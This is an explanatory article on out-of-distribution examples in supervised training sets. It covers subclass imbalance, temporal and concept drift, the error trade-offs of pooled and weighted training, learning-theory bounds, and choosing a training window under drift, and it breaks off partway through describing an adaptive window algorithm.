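# Within-class variability and concept drift as out-of-distribution data in training sets

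## Two ways a training set comes to hold out-of-distribution data

In supervised machine learning, a program learns from examples that each pair an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "chair" or a news article with the mark "relevant". The program fits a rule to the examples, and people then apply the rule to unlabeled inputs. They usually assume that the examples and the later inputs come from the same source. In many training sets, though, only some of the examples come from the same source as the later inputs, and often nobody has recorded which ones.

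Out-of-distribution data commonly enters a training set in one of two ways. The first is through within-class (or intra-class) variability, meaning differences among examples that share a label. When a label covers dissimilar kinds of thing, the collectors may gather those kinds in proportions that differ from the proportions in use. The second is through temporal drift, when the world changes over years of collection. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each: chairs come in different shapes, and a typical laptop of 2022 looks very different from one of 1992.

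### The target and the pool

A distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of an input x and a label y. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y) is how often each label occurs. P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input, which a classifier has to learn. P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within a class.

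The *target distribution* is the joint distribution on which people will judge the trained model. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) data* are training examples from any other distribution, so which examples count as OOD depends on the choice of target. It also depends on where an example came from, even if the example looks typical of the target. For instance, if the target is photographs uploaded by customers, a photograph from an old catalogue may look exactly like an upload and still be OOD, because catalogue photographs as a group differ from uploads.

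De Silva and colleagues set the problem up with n training examples from the target and m from one OOD distribution. Someone who does not know about the m extra examples will look for the rule h with the smallest average loss over everything:

1/(n + m) × Σ ℓ(h(x_i), y_i), with the sum running over all n + m examples

The loss ℓ measures how badly the prediction h(x_i) misses the label y_i. In *pooled training*, every example counts equally, wherever it came from. But people care about the target error, which is the probability that the rule mislabels a fresh draw from the target.

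Part of that error may be unavoidable. *Excess error* is what remains after subtracting the lowest error that any rule could reach on the target. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) plotted features of American school yearbook portraits by decade, and the two classes, male and female, overlapped more over time. A model could do worse on the later portraits simply because the classes are harder to tell apart, and cleaning the training set would not fix that.

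Excess error has two parts that respond differently to more data. If we collected many training sets of the same size and make-up and fitted a rule to each, the rules would scatter around their average. The amount of scatter is the *variance*, and the distance from that average to the best rule for the target is the *bias*. For example, a rule might separate two classes with a cut-off on one measurement, halfway between the class averages. If the best cut-off for the target is 0 and the OOD examples are the same two classes shifted up by 1, training sets with equal numbers of target and OOD examples give cut-offs centred on 0.5. Doubling the whole training set narrows the scatter but leaves the centre at 0.5. Adding only OOD examples also narrows the scatter, but it moves the centre towards 1, so a little OOD data can help a model that a lot of it would harm.

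### OOD data in training and OOD inputs at test time

When a training set contains out-of-distribution (OOD) data, some of its examples don't match the target. Readers who have seen the term before probably know it from OOD detection, where the training set is the standard for comparison and the task is usually to notice when a finished model receives an input unlike anything it trained on.

De Silva and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They consider finding OOD examples before training to be closer to outlier detection, whose methods search for a model that fits most of the data. They describe outlier detection as still largely unsolved for high-dimensional data such as images. If the OOD examples outnumber the target examples, these methods will discard the target examples instead of the OOD ones.

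The broader name for any mismatch is dataset shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define it as a difference between the joint distributions of the training and test data. A partly OOD training set fits this definition because its overall distribution is a mixture, with weight n/(n + m) on the target distribution and m/(n + m) on something else. They consider biased sampling and a changing environment the most important causes, and these correspond fairly well to the two forms discussed here. Their examples of biased sampling include surveys, which reach students at the researcher's own university more easily than prisoners, and remote sensors, which break down at different rates and so leave some areas over-represented.

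### A class as a mixture of subclasses

A *subclass* is a distinct kind of example inside a labelled class. Let w_k(y) be the share of class y that belongs to subclass k, and P_k(x|y) the distribution of inputs within that subclass. The class as a whole is then a mixture:

P(x|y) = Σ_k w_k(y) P_k(x|y)

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) uses a set-up of this kind, in which each example has a hidden subclass label as well as a visible class label. The subclass determines the class. For example, "bird in flight" and "bird in nest" both belong to the class "bird". The subclass labels are often missing from the data, and sometimes nobody has identified the subclasses.

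None of this makes a subclass OOD. Suppose a furniture classifier trains on 1,000 photographs of chairs, 900 of office chairs and 100 of stools. If its users also send nine photographs of office chairs for every one of a stool, the class is varied, but every photograph in it is in-distribution. If users instead send equal numbers of each, the training photographs can be counted as 200 that match the target (100 office chairs and 100 stools) and a surplus of 800 office chairs, though no fact determines which 800 of the 900 are the surplus. In the notation above, n is 200 and m is 800, so four fifths of the class is OOD, even though the photographs are the same.

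The surplus matters because pooled training weighs mistakes by frequency. In the 1,000 photographs, a percentage point of error on office chairs counts nine times as much as one on stools, whereas the users would want the two to count the same. Suppose the fitted model misclassifies 2% of office chairs and 30% of stools. (These rates are invented, though Sohoni and colleagues do report that models often do badly on rare subclasses.) Its overall error on chairs is 4.8% in the training proportions and 16% in the half-and-half target. A test set with the same nine-to-one mix as the training set would measure only the 4.8% error.

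A stool is a chair in any proportion, so a change in subclass weights leaves P(y|x) unchanged unless some subclasses resemble members of other classes. Suppose the training set also holds 1,000 tables, 200 of them small side tables, and a blurred photograph is equally likely to come from any given stool or any given side table. In the training set, the photograph shows a chair with probability 100/300, so the best guess is "table". In the target, which has 500 stools for every 1,000 chairs, the probability rises to 500/700, and the best guess is "chair". This is a small instance of *label conflict*, in which no single rule from input to label is right for both the target and the OOD data. Within-class variability can produce label conflict only where classes overlap.

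### Data collected while the world changes

*Temporal drift* means that the joint distributions P_1, P_2, ..., P_T in successive periods of collection are not all the same. The target is P_T or a later distribution, since people train models on past data and use them afterwards. If period t supplies n_t of the N examples, pooled training uses the mixture Σ_t (n_t/N) P_t. Pooling is common. For example, Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, train each model on all the data up to a given date, reasoning that real systems are periodically retrained on their whole history.

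What changes between periods can be the inputs, the label frequencies or the relation between the two. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, get all three out of one reader of real-estate news, who is looking for a flat and wants articles on dwelling houses but none on holiday homes:

- The news site hires a new editor and the writing style changes. The same topics remain relevant to the reader. This is *covariate drift*: P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not.
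- A crisis produces more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes. The style and the reader's interests stay as they were, but "relevant" is now a more frequent label. This is *label-frequency drift*, a change in P(y).
- The reader buys a house and starts to plan a holiday. Articles on holiday homes become relevant and articles on dwelling houses do not. This is *concept drift*: P(y|x) itself has changed.

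The categories are not fully separate. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, point out that P(y) cannot change unless P(x) or P(y|x) changes too. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, two classes have bell-shaped distributions centred on −1.5 and 1.5, and the class centred on 1.5 grows from half of the data to 80%. At an input of 0, where the two bells are equally high, the probability of that class rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The best cut-off moves even though the distribution within each class stays the same. Where classes overlap, then, label-frequency drift is also a mild concept drift.

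Conversely, concept drift need not produce label conflict. Webb and colleagues describe a factory that makes two products in equal numbers, each defective 10% of the time, until an improvement halves the defect rate of one. P(y|x) has changed for that product, but "not defective" remains the best prediction. The old data do harm only if the goal is to estimate the probability of a defect. With equal amounts of data from before and after the improvement, the estimate for the improved product converges to 7.5%, although the true rate is now 5%. The old data do more harm in the house-buyer example, because the old labels themselves are wrong for the new target.

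Drift can be sudden or gradual. Gama and colleagues give the examples of a chemical plant replacing a sensor with one that has a different calibration, which changes the readings immediately, and of a sensor slowly wearing out. Old conditions can also return, as in fashion. Old data that had become OOD then match the target again, so age alone is an imperfect guide to which examples to distrust.

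### The dispute over "concept drift"

Many people would take "concept drift" to mean the third item in the news example, but much of the literature uses the term for all three. Webb and colleagues define a concept as the whole joint distribution, so any change in it is concept drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, uses the same definition and lists three sources of drift: a change in P(x), a change in P(y|x), or both. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) also uses this definition, and reserves "real drift" for changes in P(y|x) and "virtual drift" for changes in P(x). Gama and colleagues use both senses. In their abstract, the term refers primarily to a changing relation between input and label, but their formal definition covers any change in the joint distribution, and they warn in a footnote that calling one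 type "real" does not mean the others are not concept drift.

Holzinger and Colletti define concept drift narrowly, as a change in P(y|x), and treat covariate shift and label shift as separate categories. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who prefer the term "concept shift", use an even narrower definition. For problems in which the input determines the label, they require that P(x) stay fixed while P(y|x) changes. Iovine and colleagues instead define concept drift as any change in the joint distribution that affects a model's predictions, whether or not time is the cause.

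Related terms are also used inconsistently. According to a list compiled by Gama and colleagues, different authors have used "virtual drift" to mean a change that leaves the decision boundary in place and a change that moves it. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) uses a table to match the competing names to their mathematical definitions.

Researchers also disagree about how often P(x) and P(y|x) change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set these cases aside because they considered them rarer than the others and impossible to solve at the time. Later authors mostly disagree that these cases are rarer. Bayram and colleagues write that the two often change at the same time, and Holzinger and Colletti write that the types of change rarely occur alone. The later view seems much more plausible for data that span decades, since it is hard to imagine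 the meaning of a label changing over thirty years while the inputs stayed the same.

From here on, *concept drift* is used in the narrow sense of temporal drift in which P(y|x) changes, whether or not P(x) also changes. The wide sense would also include datasets where only the inputs changed and every old label is still correct. *Covariate drift* is temporal drift in which P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays fixed, which Webb and colleagues would call "pure" covariate drift. Researchers can disagree about which kind of drift a dataset contains. Holzinger and Colletti find the loss of accuracy on the yearbook portraits consistent with both covariate and concept drift, while Iovine and colleagues describe the drift in those portraits as mostly a change in P(x).

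### The two forms side by side

| Question | Within-class variability | Temporal drift |
|---|---|---|
| Do the examples carry a usable order? | No. Stools do not come before or after office chairs. | Yes, if the collectors kept the dates. |
| Must the relation of label to input change? | No, though it can shift where a subclass resembles another class. | Not in covariate drift. In concept drift it changes by definition. |
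| Does the target lie inside the range of the training data? | Usually, as the same subclasses in other proportions. A subclass that the collectors missed is the exception. | Often not, because the target falls at or after the end of collection. |
| Does the OOD share grow as collection goes on? | No, so long as the collectors keep to the same method. | Yes, under steady change. After a single abrupt change it jumps and then falls. |
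| What record would identify the OOD examples? | A subclass label, together with the subclass proportions in the target. | A date, together with some idea of when the distribution changed. |

The row on the OOD share is perhaps the least obvious. If the furniture collectors keep gathering nine office chairs for every stool, the surplus office chairs remain four fifths of the class at 1,000 photographs and at 1,000,000. Under gradual drift, the share rises. Suppose a dataset grows by the same amount each year while the world changes a little each year, and the latest year is the target. Half of the data come from an earlier distribution after two years, and 90% do after ten. De Silva and colleagues note that in datasets built up over time, examples that help early on can become harmful as the OOD share rises. After an abrupt change, the share jumps and then declines. If the change follows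 ten stable years, the pool goes from no OOD data before the change to ten elevenths one year after it, and new data bring the share down to half after ten years.

The fix needed depends on the difference shown in the table's row on range. In the half-and-half case, weighting each stool nine times as heavily as each office chair restores the target proportions, and the training set already contains the information needed. In the drift case, no weighting of the data up to 2022 is guaranteed to reproduce the 2030 data.

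Dates are easy to record, and many datasets include them. Subclass labels take expert effort and a prior decision about which subclasses exist. Sohoni and colleagues try to recover subclasses by clustering a trained network's internal features, which often separate subclasses that nobody labelled. A date gives the age of an example but doesn't show whether anything relevant has changed since. A change in P(x) can show in the inputs alone. A change in P(y|x), the form of drift that makes old labels wrong, is harder to detect because it may not show in the inputs, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* notes that detecting it typically takes labelled data.

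### Laptops of 1992 and 2022

Pool photographs of laptops from 1992 and 2022, and the result is one class with two dissimilar kinds of member. It is also a textbook case of drift. The two descriptions do not compete, because a pool of periods is itself a mixture, with the period in the place of the subclass. The notation only needs weights that can depend on time:

P_t(x|y) = Σ_k w_k(t, y) P_k(x|y)

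In the simplest version, which Webb and colleagues call probabilistic drift, data come from an old concept with probability 1 − f and from a new one with probability f, and f rises from 0 to 1 over time. Their example is a faulty sensor node and its replacement, which alternate during testing until only the new node is left. During the transition, an observer who didn't know when each data point was collected would see only ordinary variability.

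Which description is more useful depends on the target. For an online shop that sells current models, photographs of machines from 1992 are OOD and can be identified by date. A recycling plant that sorts old electronics may receive both kinds of machine every day, so the 1992 photographs belong to its target. The plant's concern is whether the two kinds appear in the right proportions in the training set.

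The overlap ends where labels change. A laptop from 1992 is still a laptop, so the old photographs are correctly labelled, even though such inputs have become rare. The labels on the house-buyer's old articles, however, are now false. One could still fit these articles into the mixture by defining subclasses such as "holiday-home article, before the purchase" and "holiday-home article, after the purchase". But the two subclasses would look exactly alike and belong to opposite classes, so no rule based only on the text could tell them apart.

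Webb and colleagues consider a stream of financial records in which criminals devise a new form of fraud. This case has features of both within-class variability and concept drift. The class "fraud" gains a subclass, and P(y|x) changes for transactions that fit the new pattern, because they were probably innocent before. P(y|x) stays the same for every older kind of fraud. Old records therefore remain good training data for the older kinds, but they teach the model to classify transactions that fit the new pattern as innocent.

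## Theory of pooled training on two distributions

De Silva and colleagues worked out exactly what pooled training does in a case simple enough to derive by hand, where each input is a single number and the rule is a cut-off. They proved that the target error can be *non-monotonic* in the number of OOD examples. It can fall with the first OOD examples, then rise as more are added from the same source, and end up higher than with no OOD data.

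### A cut-off fitted to the pool

The target distribution has two equally common classes. Inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, centred on −μ for class 0 and +μ for class 1. The OOD distribution has the same two classes, with both centres shifted up by Δ. The n target examples and the m OOD examples are each split evenly between the classes.

The learner uses Fisher's linear discriminant, which here puts a threshold ĉ halfway between the two class averages and assigns everything above it to class 1. By symmetry, the best threshold for the target is 0.

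Take σ = 1 for now. A share m/(n + m) of each class has moved by Δ, so each class average moves by mΔ/(n + m) in expectation. The −μ and +μ cancel at the halfway point, which leaves

mean of ĉ = mΔ/(n + m)

Each class average rests on (n + m)/2 examples of variance 1, so its variance is 2/(n + m). The threshold is half the sum of two such averages, and halving a sum divides its variance by four:

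variance of ĉ = ¼ × (2/(n + m) + 2/(n + m)) = 1/(n + m)

A threshold at c misclassifies the class 1 inputs below it and the class 0 inputs above it. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the target error is ½[Φ(c − μ) + Φ(−c − μ)]. We still have to average this over the scatter of ĉ. Φ(ĉ − μ) is the probability that a fresh standard normal variable Z falls below ĉ − μ, or in other words that Z − ĉ falls below −μ. Since Z − ĉ is itself normal, with the two variances added together, the average has a closed form. Writing b for the mean of ĉ and v for its variance:

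expected target error = ½[Φ((b − μ)/√(1 + v)) + Φ((−b − μ)/√(1 + v))]

For any other σ, divide μ and Δ by σ first. De Silva and colleagues checked the formula against simulations, and the two agree.

### How many OOD examples are too many

Let d = Δ/σ be the shift in standard deviations and s = m/(n + m) the OOD share of the pool. Since 1/(n + m) equals (1 − s)/n, the expected squared distance between the fitted threshold and the best one, in units of σ², is

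s²d² + (1 − s)/n

As the OOD share s increases, the squared bias s²d² rises from zero, slowly at first, while the variance falls at a steady rate. For small shifts, the excess error is proportional to the sum of the two, because the error curve is flat at its lowest point. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, at an OOD share of 1/(2nd²). It returns to its starting value of 1/n at twice that share, 1/(nd²).

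Three regimes follow:

- If nd² is at most ½, the minimum lies at a share of 1 or beyond, and more OOD data always helps.
- If nd² is above ½ but d² is below (n + 1)/n, OOD data helps and then harms. It only becomes worse than having none if nd² exceeds 1.
- If d² is above (n + 1)/n, which means a shift of slightly more than one standard deviation, the first OOD example already does harm.

(The last limit treats a single example as if it were split evenly between the classes. If the examples arrive in pairs, one per class, the first pair does harm once d² exceeds (n + 2)/(2n), or about ½.)

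With 100 target examples, the rule gives these values:

| Shift d | OOD examples at the minimum | OOD examples at which the gain is gone | Squared error at the minimum (start = 1) | Squared error with unlimited OOD data (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no limit | never | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.08 | 357 | never | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.16 | 24 | 64 | 0.90 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.99 | 25 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 121 |

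When the squared error dips as OOD data is added, the depth of the dip is a fraction 1/(4nd²) of the starting value. Adding OOD data can give a higher error than using none only if nd² exceeds 1, and in that case the dip lowers the error by at most a quarter.

Collecting more target data doesn't much increase the best number of OOD examples either. Error is lowest at m = n/(2nd² − 1), which approaches 1/(2d²) as n grows. For d = 0.16 that is about 20 OOD examples, for a thousand target examples or a million. The dip in error becomes too shallow to notice long before the target set reaches a million. De Silva and colleagues expect a dip mainly when there are too few target examples to reach the lowest possible error, but a noisy problem can require many examples to reach it. With class centres at ±6 and a standard deviation of 16, they still find a dip at n = 500.

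### The size of the dip with 100 target examples

The main example in their paper has μ = 5, σ = 10 and Δ = 1.6, so μ/σ is 0.5 and d is 0.16. The classes overlap heavily, and even the best threshold misclassifies 30.854% of target inputs. The full formula gives these errors for n = 100:

| OOD examples | Expected target error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.941% |
| 24 | 30.933% |
| 64 | 30.941% |
| unlimited | 31.078% |

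De Silva and colleagues mark the minimum at m = 28, while the formula gives one near 24. The curve is so flat there that the errors at these two values differ by about 0.0001 of a percentage point.

The dip is tiny. Training on the target data alone leaves an excess error of 0.087 percentage points, and adding the best number of OOD examples removes about a tenth of it, or one mistake in roughly 12,000 predictions. The eventual harm from adding more is some 16 times larger than the gain, but still only 0.14 percentage points. The example proves that a non-monotonic error is possible, but it is not a reason to look for OOD data. Experiments, including the tests on neural networks in the same paper, are needed to determine whether the effect is ever large enough to matter.

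### The same trade-off in other models

The argument does not depend on classification. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, derive the same sum for estimating the mean of a distribution in p dimensions. With noise of variance 1 in each dimension, the pooled estimate has an expected squared error of s²G² + p/(n + m), where G is the distance between the two true means. The error is now lowest at an OOD share of p/(2nG²), so for a given total shift, a learner with more quantities to estimate can use more OOD data. Each extra quantity adds variance that the OOD data can reduce.

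Linear regression, where the task is to predict a number from p features, behaves similarly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, fit one set of coefficients to two groups of data, with a scale factor between the groups that comes out close to 1 under their assumptions. The method is therefore nearly the same as pooling. Let g² be the expected squared distance between the true coefficients of the two groups and σ² the variance of the noise. When the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, Yang and colleagues find that:

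- pooling beats target-only training for any m if g² is at most σ²p/(n − p)
- pooling loses for any m if g² is at least σ²n/(n − p)
- in between, pooling wins only while m stays below some limit.

In the simulation, with p = 100, n = 300 and σ = ½, the two limits are 0.125 and 0.375. The simulated curves behave as predicted for values of g² above and below each limit.

The lower limit is also the excess error of a model trained on the target data alone. A model trained only on unlimited OOD data would have an excess error of g². So pooling any amount of OOD data with the target data is safe if a model trained on unlimited OOD data alone would do at least as well as one trained on the target data alone. The condition nd² ≤ 1 means the same thing in the threshold model.

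De Silva and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier result had predicted non-monotonic error. This claim seems too strong, since Yang and colleagues had already described a non-monotone risk curve for regression. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (2024) has a related result for linear models that fit every training example exactly, including a precise threshold at which the pooled model outperforms the target-only one.

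### Weighting the two groups

The rise in error comes from giving every example the same weight. Suppose that someone has recorded which examples are OOD. The learner can then compute one threshold from each group and combine them, with weight w on the OOD threshold and 1 − w on the target one. The expected squared error becomes

w²d² + w²/m + (1 − w)²/n

The squared error is lowest when the OOD data has weight w = (1/n)/(d² + 1/m + 1/n), where it is lower than the target-only error by the fraction w. Since this w is always above zero, correctly weighted OOD data always reduces the error, however large the shift. A small weight w adds about w²(d² + 1/m) in squared bias and noise but removes about 2w/n in variance, and for small enough w the reduction is larger. For n = 100 and d = 0.16, the best weight for unlimited OOD data is 0.28, which removes 28% of the squared error, while pooling removes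 at most 10%.

Jain and colleagues prove this for averages in any number of dimensions and connect it to Stein's paradox, a classical result that an estimate of several averages improves when pulled towards an arbitrary point by the right amount. That amount depends on the size of the shift, which is unknown in advance, but in three or more dimensions the data alone are enough to choose a weight that helps. For practical models, they choose the weight that gives the lowest error on held-out target examples.

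They also propose an approximate law for models in general. Let E_t(n) be the excess target error after training on n target examples only, and E_o(m) the excess target error after training on m OOD examples only. Then

excess error ≈ w²E_o(∞) + [w²(E_o(m) − E_o(∞))^(1/k) + (1 − w)²E_t(n)^(1/k)]^k

where k describes how fast the error falls with more data. With k = 1, E_o(∞) = d² and sampling errors of 1/m and 1/n, this is the threshold formula again. Someone could use it to estimate how much a new source of data would help, after training a few models on each source separately.

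The weight is usually written α, but these papers define α differently. In the threshold model of De Silva and colleagues, α is the weight of each target example and 1 − α is the weight of each OOD example, so pooled training means α = ½. In the bound discussed next, α is the weight of the target group's average loss, so pooled training means α = n/(n + m). Jain and colleagues use α for the weight of the OOD group, called w above. With n = 100, m = 900 and d = 0.16, the best α is 0.96 in the first convention, 0.73 in the second and 0.27 in the third, and all three describe the same threshold.

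### A bound for any kind of rule

The formulas so far are exact but narrow. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, took the opposite approach and proved a guarantee that holds for any two distributions and any set of candidate rules of limited complexity. The learner picks the rule ĥ that minimises α times the average target error plus 1 − α times the average OOD error on the training set. Leaving out a correction for estimating D from samples, their bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

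e_T(ĥ) ≤ e_T(h_T) + 4√(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m) × √(2V log(2(n + m + 1)) + 2 log(8/δ)) + 2(1 − α)(½D + λ)

The term e_T(h_T) is the lowest target error that any candidate rule can reach. No amount of data or weighting removes it.

The middle term arises because the sample is finite. V is the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of the candidate rules as the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way. For a cut-off on a line, with either class allowed above it, V is 2. The term is smallest when every example has equal weight, and the square root containing the sample sizes is then 1/√(n + m).

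The last term is the price of using OOD data, and it vanishes at α = 1. It has two ingredients:

- D measures how different the inputs are. Take two candidate rules and find how often they disagree on each distribution. D is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of rules. Estimating it takes no labels.
- λ is the *joint error*, the lowest sum of target error and OOD error that a single candidate rule can achieve. Estimating it takes labels from both distributions.

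This term comes from comparing any rule h with the best joint rule. On each distribution, h's error differs from its rate of disagreement with the joint rule by at most the joint rule's own error, and the joint rule's two errors add up to λ. The rate of disagreement changes by at most ½D between distributions. So h's errors on the two distributions differ by at most ½D + λ, and its weighted error differs from its target error by at most (1 − α)(½D + λ). The factor 2 appears because the proof uses this bound once for the fitted rule and once for the best target rule.

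Let A stand for ½D + λ. Dropping constants and logarithms, Ben-David and colleagues find the weight that minimises the bound:

α* = 1 if n ≥ V/A²; otherwise α* = n/(n + m) × (1 + m/√((V/A²)(n + m) − nm))

In its example, where V = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the paper advises ignoring OOD data, even an infinite amount, when there are more than about 3,130 target examples. It also describes a second switch, to giving a small OOD set no weight even though target data are scarce, but the formula doesn't seem to produce this. With fewer than V/A² target examples, α* approaches 1 as m shrinks but does not reach it while any OOD data remain.

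The advice can still be useful. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative product reviews, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as the second source. As α varied, the test error curve had much the same shape as an approximation to the bound, and the α that minimised the approximation gave a low test error in each case.

### Why the bound misses the dip

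De Silva and colleagues applied the bound to pooled training in the threshold model and found it *vacuous*, meaning too loose to rule anything out. With 100 target examples, no OOD data and 95% confidence, the bound on the error is about 2.55, although an error probability can't exceed 1. The bound also showed no dip where the true error had one.

The bound misses the dip because of how its terms depend on the OOD share s. Looseness alone would not hide it, since a curve can be too high and still have the right shape. In pooled training, the sampling term is roughly proportional to √(1 − s), which falls slowly at first and steeply near s = 1, while the last term, 2sA, rises at a steady rate. Their sum is concave in s, so it cannot fall and then rise, whatever the values of n, V and A (the logarithm does not change this). In the exact formula, the variance falls steadily and the squared bias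 starts out flat, which produces a dip.

λ also includes errors unrelated to the OOD data. If Δ = 0, the two distributions are identical, but the best rule errs on 30.9% of each, so λ is 0.617. At Δ = 1.6 it is 0.618. Almost all of the joint error is ordinary class overlap, but it loosens the bound as if it were a difference between the groups. Taken literally, the formula for α* would have a learner with enough target examples discard additional data from the same distribution. Ben-David and colleagues avoid this by setting A to zero when the sources are known to be identical, but the problem remains for sources that are merely similar.

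### Joint error and label conflict

When classes do not overlap, λ is much more informative and distinguishes the two forms of OOD data fairly well. With pure within-class variability, λ is near zero for a model flexible enough to recognise both office chairs and stools. Such a model can learn all the subclasses from the pool. If its average error over the pool is zero, its error on every part is also zero, however different the parts look.

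Any remaining error may fall mostly on subclasses that are scarce in the pool, and adding data for those subclasses or weighting them more heavily can reduce it.

Learning all the subclasses requires a flexible enough model. Suppose that half of all sensor readings are normal and half are faulty, and that every faulty reading is too low in the target data and too high in the OOD data. A single cut-off can catch only one kind of fault, so λ is ½ for single cut-offs. Once the OOD examples outnumber the target ones, pooled training picks the cut-off for high readings and misses every fault in the target. A rule with two cut-offs makes no mistakes on either group, so its λ is zero. The harm came entirely from the limits of the model, since the labels never conflicted.

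The regression results of Yang and colleagues support this. When both groups have the same true coefficients and differ only in their inputs, pooling adds no bias, and its variance is never higher than that of target-only training. They also describe a family of cases in which OOD inputs distributed differently from the target help more than inputs with the target's distribution when m is smaller than n, and less when m is larger.

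Under concept drift, there may be no single rule that fits both the old and the current data. Suppose the old and current inputs have the same distribution, but a share q of them has changed its label. On each of those inputs, any rule gets either the old or the current label wrong. The best joint rule is right on all other inputs, so λ = q.

Suppose the label has changed for q = 10% of inputs, and the training set has 1,000 current examples and 900 old ones. For the affected inputs, about 100 examples carry the new label and 90 the old one. A flexible model with enough data to find the majority label for each kind of input predicts the new label, and its target error is close to zero. If the number of old examples rises to 1,100, the old label has the majority, about 110 to 100, and the model errs on all of the affected inputs, so its target error is 10%. In a small dataset, the majority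 varies by chance from one kind of input to another, so the transition is gradual. Neither a thousand times more data in both groups nor a more flexible model would change this result, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to choose between the labels. A date attached to each example would supply that information, at least for the periods the training set covers. Without dates, the remaining remedy is to give old examples less weight or drop them, which is why the choice of a training window matters under drift.

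The bound works quite well in this example. D is zero because the inputs have not changed, and with unlimited data the bound on the target error is 2 × s × 10%. When the OOD share s is one half, this equals 10%, which is the error that appears as soon as the old examples gain the majority. The bound is harder to use in practice, because unlabelled data reveal only D, which is zero here despite the drift. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that λ is hard to estimate, since anyone with enough labelled target data to do so would hardly need the other source. They assumed λ was negligible for product reviews, which is reasonable for the meaning of "excellent" but would not be for labels collected over decades.

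The threshold model is a case of label conflict. Moving both class centres by Δ also moves the best threshold from 0 to Δ. For any input between 0 and Δ, the best guess is class 1 in the target and class 0 in the OOD data. In the worked example, about 5.6% of target inputs fall there. The conflict is mild. At an input of 0, the probability of class 1 is 50% in the target and 46% in the OOD data.

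Suppose instead that the OOD classes sit at −2μ and +2μ, with the same standard deviation as before. These examples may look very different from the target data, but the best threshold is still 0. The fitted threshold has mean 0 and variance 1/(n + m), so every additional OOD example lowers the expected target error. The rise in target error in the original model therefore comes from the displaced boundary, and the model is no evidence that variety within a class is harmful when one simple rule still fits all of it.

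## Theory of training data that drifts over time

When every example has a date, we can train on the last r examples, the *window*, and drop everything older, without working out which examples are OOD. The difficulty is choosing r. A longer window reaches further into the past, so the bias depends on the window's length, whereas in a pool of two sources it depended on the OOD share.

### The best window under steady drift

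Let Δ now stand for the most that the distribution can change between one example and the next (in the threshold model it was the shift between two sources). An example from t steps ago comes from a distribution at most tΔ away from the current one, so a window of r examples has a *drift error* of at most rΔ. The *sampling error*, which comes from having only r examples, shrinks like 1/√r. Leaving out constants, the total is

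error(r) = 1/√r + rΔ

Its derivative, −1/(2r^(3/2)) + Δ, is zero at

r = (1/(2Δ))^(2/3)

At this length the sampling error is (2Δ)^(1/3) and the drift error is exactly half of that, which makes the total about 1.89 × Δ^(1/3). For Δ = 0.001, the best window holds about 63 examples and the total is about 0.19:

| Window r | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.326 |
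| 63 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 250 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.313 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.032 |

The minimum is fairly flat, and any window between 40 and 100 examples keeps the total at or below 0.20. The value 0.19 is an upper bound without its constants, so it should not be read as a predicted error rate. If we used the average distance within the window instead of the largest, the drift term would halve and the best window would grow to 100. The scaling stays the same under such changes. If the drift is one eighth as fast, the best window is four times as long and the error is half as large.

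With a fixed distribution, the sampling error goes to zero as data accumulate. Under steady drift, the total error stops falling at the order of Δ^(1/3), where Δ is the change in the distribution between consecutive examples. A longer record does not lower this limit, because it only adds older examples. Faster collection does, because the distribution changes less between examples, but halving the error requires eight times the collection rate.

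For rules of VC dimension V, the sampling error becomes √(V/r) and the best total is of order (VΔ)^(1/3). Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, credit Philip Long with showing that a learner can reach this rate. Barve and Long (1997), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, prove that no learner can do better in general. They show that a learner can come within ε of the best rule only if the drift per example is at most about ε³/V. Solving for ε gives the same cube-root rate.

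Barve and Long also analyse the case where only the inputs drift and a fixed rule labels them without error. A learner can then tolerate drift Δ of order ε²/V, up to a logarithm, so the error grows with the square root of VΔ instead of the cube root. With V = 1 and Δ = 0.001, the error falls from the order of 0.1 to the order of 0.03. Covariate drift therefore seems to raise the error less than concept drift does, although part of the difference may come from assuming noise-free labels. An earlier paper, *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, studies the reverse case, where the input distribution is fixed and only the labelling rule changes.

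### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula needs Δ, which people rarely know. They can't easily estimate it either, because each moment may supply a single example, and one example reveals almost nothing about the distribution behind it. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, found a way round this. Their algorithm never estimates the drift, and only checks whether doubling the window looks safe:

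1. Start with r = 1.
2. Compute the average loss of every candidate rule on the last r examples and on the last 2r, and take the largest difference between the two over all the rules.
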